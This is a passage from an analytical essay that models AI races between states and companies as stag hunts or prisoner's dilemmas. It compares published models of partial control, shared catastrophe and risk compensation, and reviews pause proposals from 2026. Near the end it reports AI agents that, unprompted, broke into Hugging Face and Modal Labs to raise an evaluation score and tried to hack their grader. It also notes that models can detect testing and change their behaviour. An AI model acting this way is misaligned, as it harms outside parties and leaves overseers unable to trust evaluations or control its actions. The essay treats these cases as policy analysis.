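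L does not appear in the condition for starting a race, so making defeat more frightening never turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does make states quicker to join a race they think has already begun. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay also quotes, argued in 2024 that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain from it. He is probably right, but a government that doubles its estimates of both V and D still needs 90 percent control before it will start a race.

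### How much trust restraint requires

In the stag-hunt range a state has to bet on its rival. Compared with refraining, racing costs 9 − 10q if the rival refrains and gains q if the rival races. If the state thinks these are equally likely, racing is the better bet once 11q exceeds 9, or above about 82 percent control. The state needs more trust as control improves:

| Control | Chance of the rival refraining that makes restraint the better bet |
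|---|---|
| 10% | above 1% |
| 50% | above 11% |
| 70% | above 26% |
| 82% | above 51% |
| 88% | above 81% |
| 90% | certainty needed |

At 50 percent control, a state should refrain even if it thinks its rival will probably race, because even a small chance of avoiding a disaster is worth so much. At 88 percent, it should race unless it is fairly sure its rival will refrain. A race therefore becomes more likely as control improves, well before it becomes inevitable.

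*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes a critical level of trust below which states abandon restraint. This level is lower when mutual racing is much worse than mutual restraint. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. These payoffs put the critical level at one in nine, the same as at 50 percent control in the table.

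A state that doubts it can control a superintelligent system may still build one if it thinks waiting is riskier. Suppose the United States is 90 percent confident that it can control such a system. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and waiting a 20 percent chance, so it builds. If it thought the chance of China building was only 5 percent, it would do better to wait. The American decision depends on a guess about China, and China presumably has to make a similar guess about the United States.

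### Where the danger peaks

The chance of disaster depends on how states behave in the stag-hunt range, and the table compares three possibilities. Trusting states refrain whenever mutual restraint is stable. Wary states each assume the other is as likely to refrain as to race. Fatalistic states race whenever they have any control.

| Control | Trusting states | Wary states | Fatalistic states |
|---|---|---|---|
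| 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 85% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 91% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For trusting states, increasing control from 85 to 91 percent raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 9 percent. Each state's expected payoff falls from 0 to −0.81, even though the technology has become safer. This is an extreme case of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each risk has become smaller. Further improvements in control reduce the danger, because both states are already racing and can't respond by racing more.

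Wary states start to race at about 82 percent control, so the danger peaks earlier and higher, at about 18 percent. Fatalistic states never refrain from racing, so better control always makes them safer, and they face the most danger when control is just above zero.

The claim that partial control is more dangerous than either full control or none holds in some form for all three, but with different consequences. A modest improvement in control can be harmful if rivals are capable of restraint, but is good if they are going to race anyway.

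The dangerous "middle" can also be close to full control. For trusting states, the danger peaks at the level of control where a race first becomes irresistible. The chance of disaster there is V/(V+D), where V is the value of winning and D is the harm from a disaster. That is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad, which puts the peak at 99 percent control. The expected harm does not fall with the chance of disaster, because a 10 percent chance of losing 9 is an expected loss of 0.9, while a 1 percent chance of losing 99 is an expected loss of 0.99.

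These numbers reflect how decision-makers value the outcomes, which may differ from how everyone else values them. One commenter on the essay noted that someone who builds superintelligence quickly might live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. An executive who believed this could value winning almost as much as he feared disaster, and would then be willing to start a race at little more than 50 percent control.

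### Control that states only think they have

The model can easily include states that overestimate their control, because a state's choice depends on its estimate of q, while the outcome depends on the real q. If two states believe they have 95 percent control but really have 60 percent, they will race, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

Because states can misjudge their control, the existence of a race is poor evidence that racing is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city cannot tell which from how hard the others are pulling. Grace argues that people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on agreements. Both justifications require racing to be in the rivals' interest,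 so the fact that they are racing is not enough.

Under partial control, a race can start if just one state overestimates its chance of controlling the AI. Suppose the real chance is 85 percent, and each of two trusting states has an independent 20 percent chance of putting it above 90 percent, which would lead it to race. The chance that at least one of them starts a race is then 36 percent. The other will join in even if its estimate is correct, because staying out would leave the 15 percent chance of disaster unchanged. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a related problem called the unilateralist's curse, in which several actors judge separately whether something is safe and the least cautious of them decides the outcome for all.

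There are reasons to expect the errors to be mostly overestimates of control. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments and companies complacent. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which people have come to trust because it has not failed yet. They also point out that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior in response. A developer might then honestly measure 95 percent control in tests but have much less in use, and that measurement would still start a race.

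Opinion could move the other way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that people increasingly see a loss of control as costly, which would make a moratorium more attractive to self-interested states. In the model, this means that states perceive a higher D. The paper cites polls, warnings from leading researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety the same year.

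The evidence about the public is fairly strong. Pew found in February 2026 that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. The evidence about governments is weaker. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Rendall and colleagues think his administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. In the model, governments make the choice, so polls matter only as far as they change what governments do.

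### Profits first, failure later

A single probability hides differences between the kinds of partial control. Random failures at a known rate are the easiest to fit into the model, but a rate per task can be misleading. If any one failure would be a shared disaster, a failure rate of 1 percent per task puts q at only 0.37 for a race of a hundred tasks, and trusting states should stay out of the race. If the failures are ordinary accidents, D is small and states will race even with quite poor control. With D at a quarter of V, for example, a state gains from racing alone if q is above 0.2. An army with an unreliable drone is in roughly this situation, which need not endanger anyone else's survival.

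Fading control changes the calculation more, because a system can earn money or win battles for years before it becomes too capable to control. Suppose a state that races alone receives an early gain, E, before anyone finds out whether its most advanced system will obey. Racing alone is now worthwhile when q is greater than (D−E)/(V+D). In the worked example, an early gain of 1 lowers the control needed from 90 to 80 percent, and an early gain of more than 9 lowers it to zero. A state would then race toward a system it knew it could never control, because the early gain would outweigh the eventual disaster.

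Leaders may also care less about a disaster because it is far off. If they give it a third of its full weight, D falls from 9 to 3, and a race starts at 75 percent control, where the real chance of disaster is 25 percent. This happens even though nobody has misjudged the technology, because leaders count the early gains in full and most of the harm at a discount.

Abraham and colleagues include early returns in a repeated version of their game. In each round, both countries choose normal or accelerated development, and both earn something from ordinary progress until AGI arrives. Suppose the danger of acceleration is 4 units greater than the expected advantage of getting ahead, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. A country can then expect nine rounds of ordinary returns before AGI. If acceleration earns it an extra 0.5 per round, it gains 4.5 in total. That is more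 than 4, so restraint is no longer stable, although it would have been on the final payoffs alone. This assumes that each country sticks to its first choice. If a country could punish its rival by accelerating in later rounds, restraint would be easier to sustain.

Rare-case failure combines early profits with overconfidence, because each profitable year raises the owner's estimate of q. Suppose the real figure is 70 percent and a good record has persuaded both states that it is 95 percent. They race, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent, three times the highest figure that well-informed, trusting states would ever face. I would expect this to be the most common way for partial control to start a dangerous race, since

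 it requires neither reckless leaders nor a system that looks unsafe.

### What the model leaves out

The model stops when one state wins, on the assumption that the first advanced system can prevent or defeat any later one. Roussel and colleagues make the same simplification and list it as a limitation, because a loser might keep building. If both systems end up running, joining a rival's race at 80 percent control raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 36 percent, assuming that the systems fail independently and that either failure is enough for a disaster. The danger then depends on whether the state joins, and refraining becomes the better reply.

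If control is below about 89 percent in the worked example, each state now does best to hold back whatever its rival does. The range that produces a stag hunt shrinks to between 89 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent both states race as before, but because two systems are running, the chance of disaster at 91 percent control rises from 9 percent to 17. The conjecture looks much better under this assumption, since rational states would avoid poorly controlled AI without having to trust each other. Whether the assumption is right depends on whether a winner could stop everyone else.

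The model also assumes that a state racing alone is certain to win, but in practice its rival might notice and start racing too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) allows for this with a separate probability that the first state to break an agreement goes on to win, which is close to 50 percent if the other side detects the violation quickly. Adding this probability to the worked example makes restraint more stable. If the first racer wins only 75 percent of the time, a state benefits from starting a race only when control is above about 95 percent, instead of 90. A state never benefits from starting a race if the first racer wins only half the time.

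Real developers can choose how fast to go as well as whether to go. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. With illustrative numbers, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. Danger in this model grows gradually, without the sudden jump from restraint to racing.

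Because developers can also work on safety, racing may not be a state's best response to a rival that is already racing. In Grace's example, unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and half the benefit of a player's safety work reaches the opponent. The player does best to put all its effort into safety, even though it will certainly lose the race, because it would rather the opponent win safely than win unsafely itself. The two-state model doesn't include this option, since a state that stays out of a race can't make its rival's system any safer.

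Gradual deployment spreads the danger over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario, with numbers that are not estimates, in which development takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if nobody slows down. Three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months, so the chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months is only about 29 percent. A state could therefore race for a while, take the early gains and stop before the worst part. The two-state model does not allow this, so it probably makes partial control look more like a single gamble than it would be.

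In Gan's scenario, safety research can continue while development is paused, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Restraint therefore improves control as well as postponing the choice, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium, as it is in the simpler model.

States could also learn from accidents, with mixed results. If two states have 85 percent control and believe they have 92, a contained accident might lower their estimates to below 90 percent and make restraint stable again. But engineers would also study the accident and fix its cause. If that raised real control to 92 percent, both states would have good reason to start racing.

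## Does the shared danger of losing control stop a race?

In the two-state model, fear of a disaster can stop a state from starting a race but not from joining one. Published models give sharply different results. In one, the size of the disaster makes no difference to whether rivals race. In others, a large enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable, and in one of these a state may do best to hold back even while its rival races. All the published models include a prize, a disaster that hurts both sides and some chance of losing control. They differ over whether the rival will race anyway, whether a state that holds back can still win, and who bears the loss.

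### How the disaster cancels out

According to investment theory, firms should put off an irreversible project when its outcome is very uncertain. Yet the United States and China were speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. In *The Suicide Region* (2025), the finance researcher David Tan explained this as a race to be the first to deploy AGI. The May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, keeps the argument and develops the remedies further.

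The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader bears the cost I of building the system. With probability π the system is aligned and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster, and each state loses D.

- Leader's payoff: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower's payoff: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers leading to following when the first payoff is larger than the second. Both payoffs include the expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels and the condition becomes (1 − 2S)πV > I. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), a state prefers to lead whenever πV exceeds the cost of building, I, however large the loss from a disaster would be.

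Suppose that building costs 1, the system is 80 percent likely to be aligned, a disaster costs each state 20 and the winner takes everything. Leading then beats following once the prize is worth more than 1.25. But leading is better than having no AGI at all only once the prize is worth more than 6.25, because the leader also has to accept an expected loss of 4 from a disaster. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If the prize is worth 5, the leader can expect −1 and the follower −4, so each state would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling the cost of the disaster leaves the lower limit at 1.25 and raises the upper one to 11.25. A worse disaster therefore makes the suicide region larger. (The paper adds a condition for the region to exist that does not follow from its two thresholds. When the winner takes everything, any shared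 danger at all is enough.)

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that decides against a first strike survives, so waiting is worth 0. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize were worth more than 6.25. That is also the upper limit of the suicide region, and the formulas for the two are identical when the winner takes everything. So the disaster deters a nuclear attacker but not an AGI developer only because Tan assumes that waiting is safe for the nuclear state, while an AGI developer that waits sees its rival deploy. If a state could count on its rival to hold back, waiting would be worth 0 in the AGI race too, and the state would weigh the full loss from disaster against the prize.

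At a prize of 5, the suicide region is a stag hunt. Each state gets 0 if both wait, −1 if it deploys alone and −4 if only its rival deploys. The revised paper defends its more pessimistic reading on the grounds that it models the decision to deploy when the race is already under way and the opponent accelerates by default.

A better reason to worry is that an understanding that holds today can fail because both states expect it to fail later. If the prize keeps growing, it will eventually pass 6.25, and each state will then want to deploy whatever the other does. A state that expects this will want to deploy just before then, when it would lose almost nothing by leading and 4 by following. Its rival can work this out and will want to deploy a little earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to where the prize is worth only 1.25 and leading is no better than following.

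Better control would stop this. Tan assumes that alignment becomes more likely the longer researchers work on safety. If the probability of alignment is 99 percent instead of 80, the suicide region in the example shrinks to prizes between about 1.01 and 1.21. A pause would only have to last until control was good enough that a state would gain little by deploying early.

A worse disaster encourages racing in one case, when a state believes that its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. Suppose it puts the chances at 80 percent for its own system and 70 percent for its rival's. By deploying first, it cuts the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 2 if a disaster means a loss of 20. That is more than the cost of building, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium" and says that the heads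 of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their companies' work in this way, although the three companies cannot all be the safest.

### When the rival might hold back

Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, use a single table to show when the expected loss from disaster cancels out of a country's choice and when it doesn't. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first, while a country at the normal pace has only a probability x of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both bear the expected loss from disaster, c.

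Take A = 10, B = 2, x = 25 percent and c = 3. The payoffs to the country choosing the row are:

| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

In the right-hand column, the country loses 3 to the danger whatever it does, so accelerating gains it 2 however large that loss is, which is Tan's cancellation. In the left-hand column, the country avoids the loss entirely by keeping to the normal pace, and avoiding a loss of 3 outweighs the 2 it could gain by accelerating. If the loss, c, were 1, accelerating would be better in both columns and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from getting ahead, is greater than c.

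Abraham and colleagues assume that the full danger of losing control applies if even one country accelerates, including when the careful country wins the race. Keeping to the normal pace while the rival accelerates therefore never makes anyone safer. This assumption may be too pessimistic, since a careful country that won would presumably deploy a carefully built system.

Early returns can undermine restraint in the repeated game, but repetition also lets countries punish each other. Suppose both agree to accelerate permanently as soon as either one cheats. A country that cheats then gets extra returns for one round instead of every round until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, restraint is stable as long as each country earns more per round when both hold back than when both accelerate. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain for punishment, and the outcome again depends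 on whether the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

RAND's other model gives less reason to expect repeated play to encourage cooperation. In Root's series of games between the United States and China, repeated play intensifies the competition, as do new "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems to other countries. Even a 2 percent annual risk of disaster adds up to about a 45 percent chance of at least one disaster in 30 years, but this affects leaders' decisions only if they look that far ahead.

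Katzke and Futerman reach a trust dilemma without estimating any of these quantities. They start from what Americans who want to race assume, a decisive military advantage for the winner and well-informed states that put survival first, and argue that anyone who accepts this should not want to race. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. As Scott Alexander also argued, being first would be decisive only after a very sudden leap in capability, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control.
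2. A system that could defeat every other army could defeat its owner's army too, so losing control of it would threaten the owner's survival.
3. A rival that understood this would have reason to attack the data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. The project would be too big to hide, and if spies could get in, the rival could copy the work and keep pace.
4. Even a system under perfect control would put overwhelming power in the hands of the few people who commanded it, which could end democracy in the country that built it.

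Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence than be the only one to build it, which makes the race a trust dilemma. They say states have this preference if the chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is more than negligible.

That does not follow, because a state might accept a 5 percent chance of disaster for a large enough prize. The argument depends more on its assumption about motives. A state that cares only about survival gains little by winning if its rival is holding back anyway, so even a small chance of disaster is too much for it. In the two-state model, its V is tiny compared with D. But Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei calling in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Leaders who want superiority for its own sake have a larger V, and if they can control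 the AI well enough, their trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

### When a state can pause and still win

Roussel and colleagues are the most optimistic about restraint. In their model, a state that pauses may still win the race, and if it does, its system is perfectly safe. Pausing can therefore prevent a disaster even when the rival races, which gives a state some reason to pause.

Each state chooses a level of safety, s, which is the chance that it avoids catastrophe if it wins. Pausing means s = 1. Racing means s = 0.85, a 15 percent chance of disaster, which the paper takes from surveys of AI researchers. In those surveys, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a disaster costs C. State i, facing rival j, expects:

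P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

The chance of winning depends on which state is ahead, on how uncertain the race is (σ), and on whether one state is racing while the other pauses. Take equal rivals with W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and σ = 0.1. If both states do the same thing, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins about 82 percent of the time. The payoffs to one state are then as follows, for three different costs of disaster:

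| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When the harm from a disaster only equals the value of a safe win, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this preemption. When the harm is five times the value of a win, each state does best by copying its rival, which they call trust. When it is ten times the value, each state does better by pausing even if its rival races, and the result is safe harmony.

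The paper gives a formula for each boundary. If P is the state's chance of winning when both choose the same policy, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures the speed gained by racing, then:

- pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1
- pausing is the best reply to a rival that races if C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

In the example, B is 1.5 and P is 0.5. Mutual pausing is therefore stable once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (the first boundary), and it requires no trust once a disaster is more than about 8.9 times as bad (the second).

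The second boundary is high because a state that pauses against a racer gives up most of its chance of winning and reduces the chance of disaster only from 15 percent to 12.3 percent. The reduction comes from the 18 percent of cases in which the paused state still wins. With more uncertainty (σ = 0.2), a paused state beats a racer 32 percent of the time, and the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

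The fourth outcome, subversion, requires one state to be well ahead. The leader's advantage lets it pause, but pausing gives the laggard an opening, and the laggard races because it sees no other chance of winning. With σ back at 0.1 and a leader that would win 88 percent of the time if both states followed the same policy, subversion occurs when the harm from a disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning.

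The boundaries also depend on how safe racing is:

| Chance that a racing winner avoids disaster | Mutual pausing is stable above | Pausing beats racing against a racer above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | C ≈ 0 | C ≈ 73 |
| 70% | C ≈ 0.6 | C ≈ 21 |
| 85% | C ≈ 1.6 | C ≈ 8.9 |
| 95% | C ≈ 2.9 | C ≈ 5.2 |
| 99% | C ≈ 3.8 | C ≈ 4.2 |

In this model, a state that takes less care also moves faster. At 50 percent safety, a lone racer is almost certain to win but causes a disaster half the time, so it does no better than if it paused alongside its rival, even if a disaster does no harm beyond the loss of the prize. A state that pauses while its rival races at this safety level has less than a 1 percent chance of winning. Pausing therefore hardly changes the risk of disaster, so the harm from a disaster nearly cancels out when the state compares racing with pausing, and the result is close to Tan's.

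As racing becomes almost perfectly safe, both boundaries approach 4. They have this limit because safer racers are slower, so a nearly safe racer is hardly faster than a paused state and has little to gain by racing. If a lone racer won 82 percent of the time however careful it was, the first boundary would keep rising, to about 38 at 99 percent safety. Whether safer AI systems make restraint harder to sustain therefore depends a good deal on whether developers gain speed by being careless.

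The word "pause" also makes the result look stronger than it is. When both states pause, one of them still gets a perfectly safe superintelligence, so each has an even chance of the full prize. A real moratorium would give neither side the prize while it lasted. If mutual restraint were worth 0 instead of 0.5, as it is in the two-state model, the first boundary at 85 percent safety would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7, so governments would have to fear a disaster more than three times as much for a moratorium to be stable.

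This difference also changes how the fear of defeat affects a race. Katzke and Futerman think a state would regard being at a rival's mercy as no better than a disaster. On Roussel's scale, with W = 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so a disaster is then worth 0 too, and both states race. In Katzke and Futerman's game, the same preference has the opposite result because nobody is defeated if both states hold back. A government that fears defeat above all may therefore accept an agreement that stops both sides but reject one that only slows them down, since one side would still win the slower race.

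### Who pays for the disaster

The cases so far assume that a disaster harms both states equally. The RAND example shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that the danger lowers the payoff of each country that accelerates by 3 and does not affect a country that keeps to the normal pace. Against an accelerating rival, the normal pace is now worth 4 and accelerating is worth 3. Keeping to the normal pace is then a country's best reply whatever its rival does, although a country that accelerates loses no more than before. The conjecture that nobody would race for AI beyond anyone's control is therefore most likely to hold when an accident ruins only the country that causes it.

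*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses this idea to look for remedies. It first works out when deployment would be worthwhile for both states taken together. In the earlier example, the prize would have to be worth at least 11.25, because both states' losses of 20 count. A state with no rival to fear would still deploy at 6.25, since it would ignore the other state's loss. Deployment would therefore be somewhat premature even without any competitive pressure.

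Tan's main remedy is a deposit that a developer must hand over before deployment, through escrow or a catastrophe bond, and loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The penalty falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice the damage the disaster does to one state, or 40 in the example. This assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be misaligned. But he also says that an uncertified developer would lose it whether or not anything went wrong. If the loss is certain, the deposit could be much smaller, at 8 in the example.

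He accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the deposit would work best for disasters that people survive. Enforcement is a bigger obstacle when the rivals are states, because no authority can demand a deposit from both the United States and China the way a government can from companies under its jurisdiction.

Another remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were sure of about 44 percent of it, neither state in the example would want to deploy before the prize reached 11.25. The necessary share gets closer to half as the disaster gets worse. But sharing is most needed when winning brings total dominance, and a totally dominant winner could keep everything. The loser would have to believe the promise of a share before the race ended, while it could still act.

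Tan expects inspections to help at first, because a state that can see that its rival is years away from AGI has no reason to hurry. But if inspections show that the rival is about to succeed, the state that is behind may deploy an unsafe system in self-defense. He therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize.

The threat of attack also falls on the racer alone. If a state expected an attack on its data centers as soon as it got close to superintelligence, racing would be less attractive to it, even without a treaty or regulator. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is very credible, because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They add that governments might risk war anyway, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, particularly if a rival's AI were visibly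 improving itself at great speed. This kind of deterrence replaces some of the danger of losing control with a danger of war.

### What developers and governments did in 2026

Tan predicts that a limited accident would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. An incident in the summer of 2026 came close to testing this prediction. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. The damage was small, but nobody had told the agents to attack these companies, and they also tried to hack the program that was grading them.

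Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. In August OpenAI announced that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. At the start of September, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training after similar but less severe incidents.

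These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody ever slows down alone. They fit Tan's model better than they may seem to, because OpenAI bore much of the harm from the breach. Its own agents had attacked other companies, and a Senate investigation followed. The pauses do not show that a company would stop because of a danger it shared equally with its rivals. OpenAI also did not hold GPT-6 Astra back for long. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, already cite the safety report that OpenAI published for it.

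People in the industry were meanwhile asking for a slowdown that would apply to everyone. In June, Anthropic proposed an internationally coordinated pause, or at least a slower pace, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,134 of them signed on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

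The signers of the statement asked for less than some of the headlines suggested. Their single request, which SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* quotes in full, was for the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not promise to slow down.

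Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how they might go wrong. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the development of the next AI and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two of alignment research could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

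1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

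Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. This would make it easier to check a promise to slow down, but it is not a promise to slow down, and Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman agreed with him and offered outside evaluators access as well. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". (Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers.)

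Companies' calls for a slowdown don't show that they are in a stag hunt and only need to trust one another. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, because it too would want everyone to slow down, though it would gain even more if only its rivals did. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of something similar, arguing that the plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A company would give better evidence by slowing down first, at a real disadvantage to itself, and staying slow while it waited for the others. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic itself has gone back and forth on doing this.

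Companies have one advantage over states, because a government can bind all of them at once. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models. She also wanted the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. In models of arms races, stopping those sales makes a leader that pauses more likely to win anyway, so the United States could slow down at less risk. It would do nothing to persuade China that slowing down was in its own interest.

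Governments have shown less interest in slowing down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the agreement among the companies rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. President Trump was one of them. Rendall and colleagues quote him declaring that same month that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Tan's cancellation depends on an assumption that was still doubtful in October 2026, namely that the rival will race anyway. But if the American government acted on that assumption, it could lead China to race.

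## Can making AI safer make a race more dangerous?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, an effect known as risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many later studies found little or no such effect, though the evidence is stronger for NASCAR, the American stock-car series. The effect can hardly be zero everywhere. In the essay's example, drivers would obviously take more care if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests.

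In the two-state model, which gives developers only two choices, better control could make a disaster more likely by starting a race. Real developers also choose how powerful a system to release, so safer AI can tempt them to release a more powerful one even when they are already racing.

### Risk compensation without a rival

A developer with no competitors may also respond to safer AI by taking more risk. In the essay's model, a lab chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe.

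The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is below k. Above k, raising S lowers the chance of survival, because the lab adds enough capability to more than cancel the safety gain. When k = 1, the lab deploys nothing if S is 1 or less, and survival is certain. At S = 2, it deploys a system with C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. That chance falls to 47 percent at S = 4 and approaches 37 percent as S rises further.

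This result depends on more capability always bringing some gain. Suppose instead that raising C above 3 brings no benefit. The result is the same up to S = 4, but beyond that the lab gains nothing by taking more risk, and survival rises to 69 percent at S = 8 and 90 percent at about S = 28. So the danger first rises and then falls as safety improves. Aircraft followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anybody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work made each flight safer without making pilots reckless, because passengers gain little from reckless flying.

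Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call the middle stretch a "dangerous valley" and attribute it to harm that falls on people other than the developer. Suppose a developer gains 1 from deploying a system, but would lose 10 in a disaster, while society as a whole, including the developer, would lose 100. The developer benefits from deployment once the risk is below 10 percent. If nobody else benefits, society does so only when the risk is below 1 percent. Safety work that cuts the risk from 15 percent to 5 percent therefore leaves society worse off, because the developer will now deploy the system, while work that cuts it to 0.5 percent leaves society better off.

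### A race with a choice of what to deploy

Rivalry adds a second pressure, because one side's bolder deployment pushes the other to be bolder too. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study this in a game between two states. (It is a working paper, and economists were still citing the November 2022 draft in September 2026.) The game runs in rounds:

1. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. After each round, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up by one.
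2. Each state waits or deploys a version of the technology, with a capability no higher than its knowledge. A state at level 2 can deploy a version of capability 2 (full deployment) or a weaker version that it understands better (partial deployment). A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy fully.
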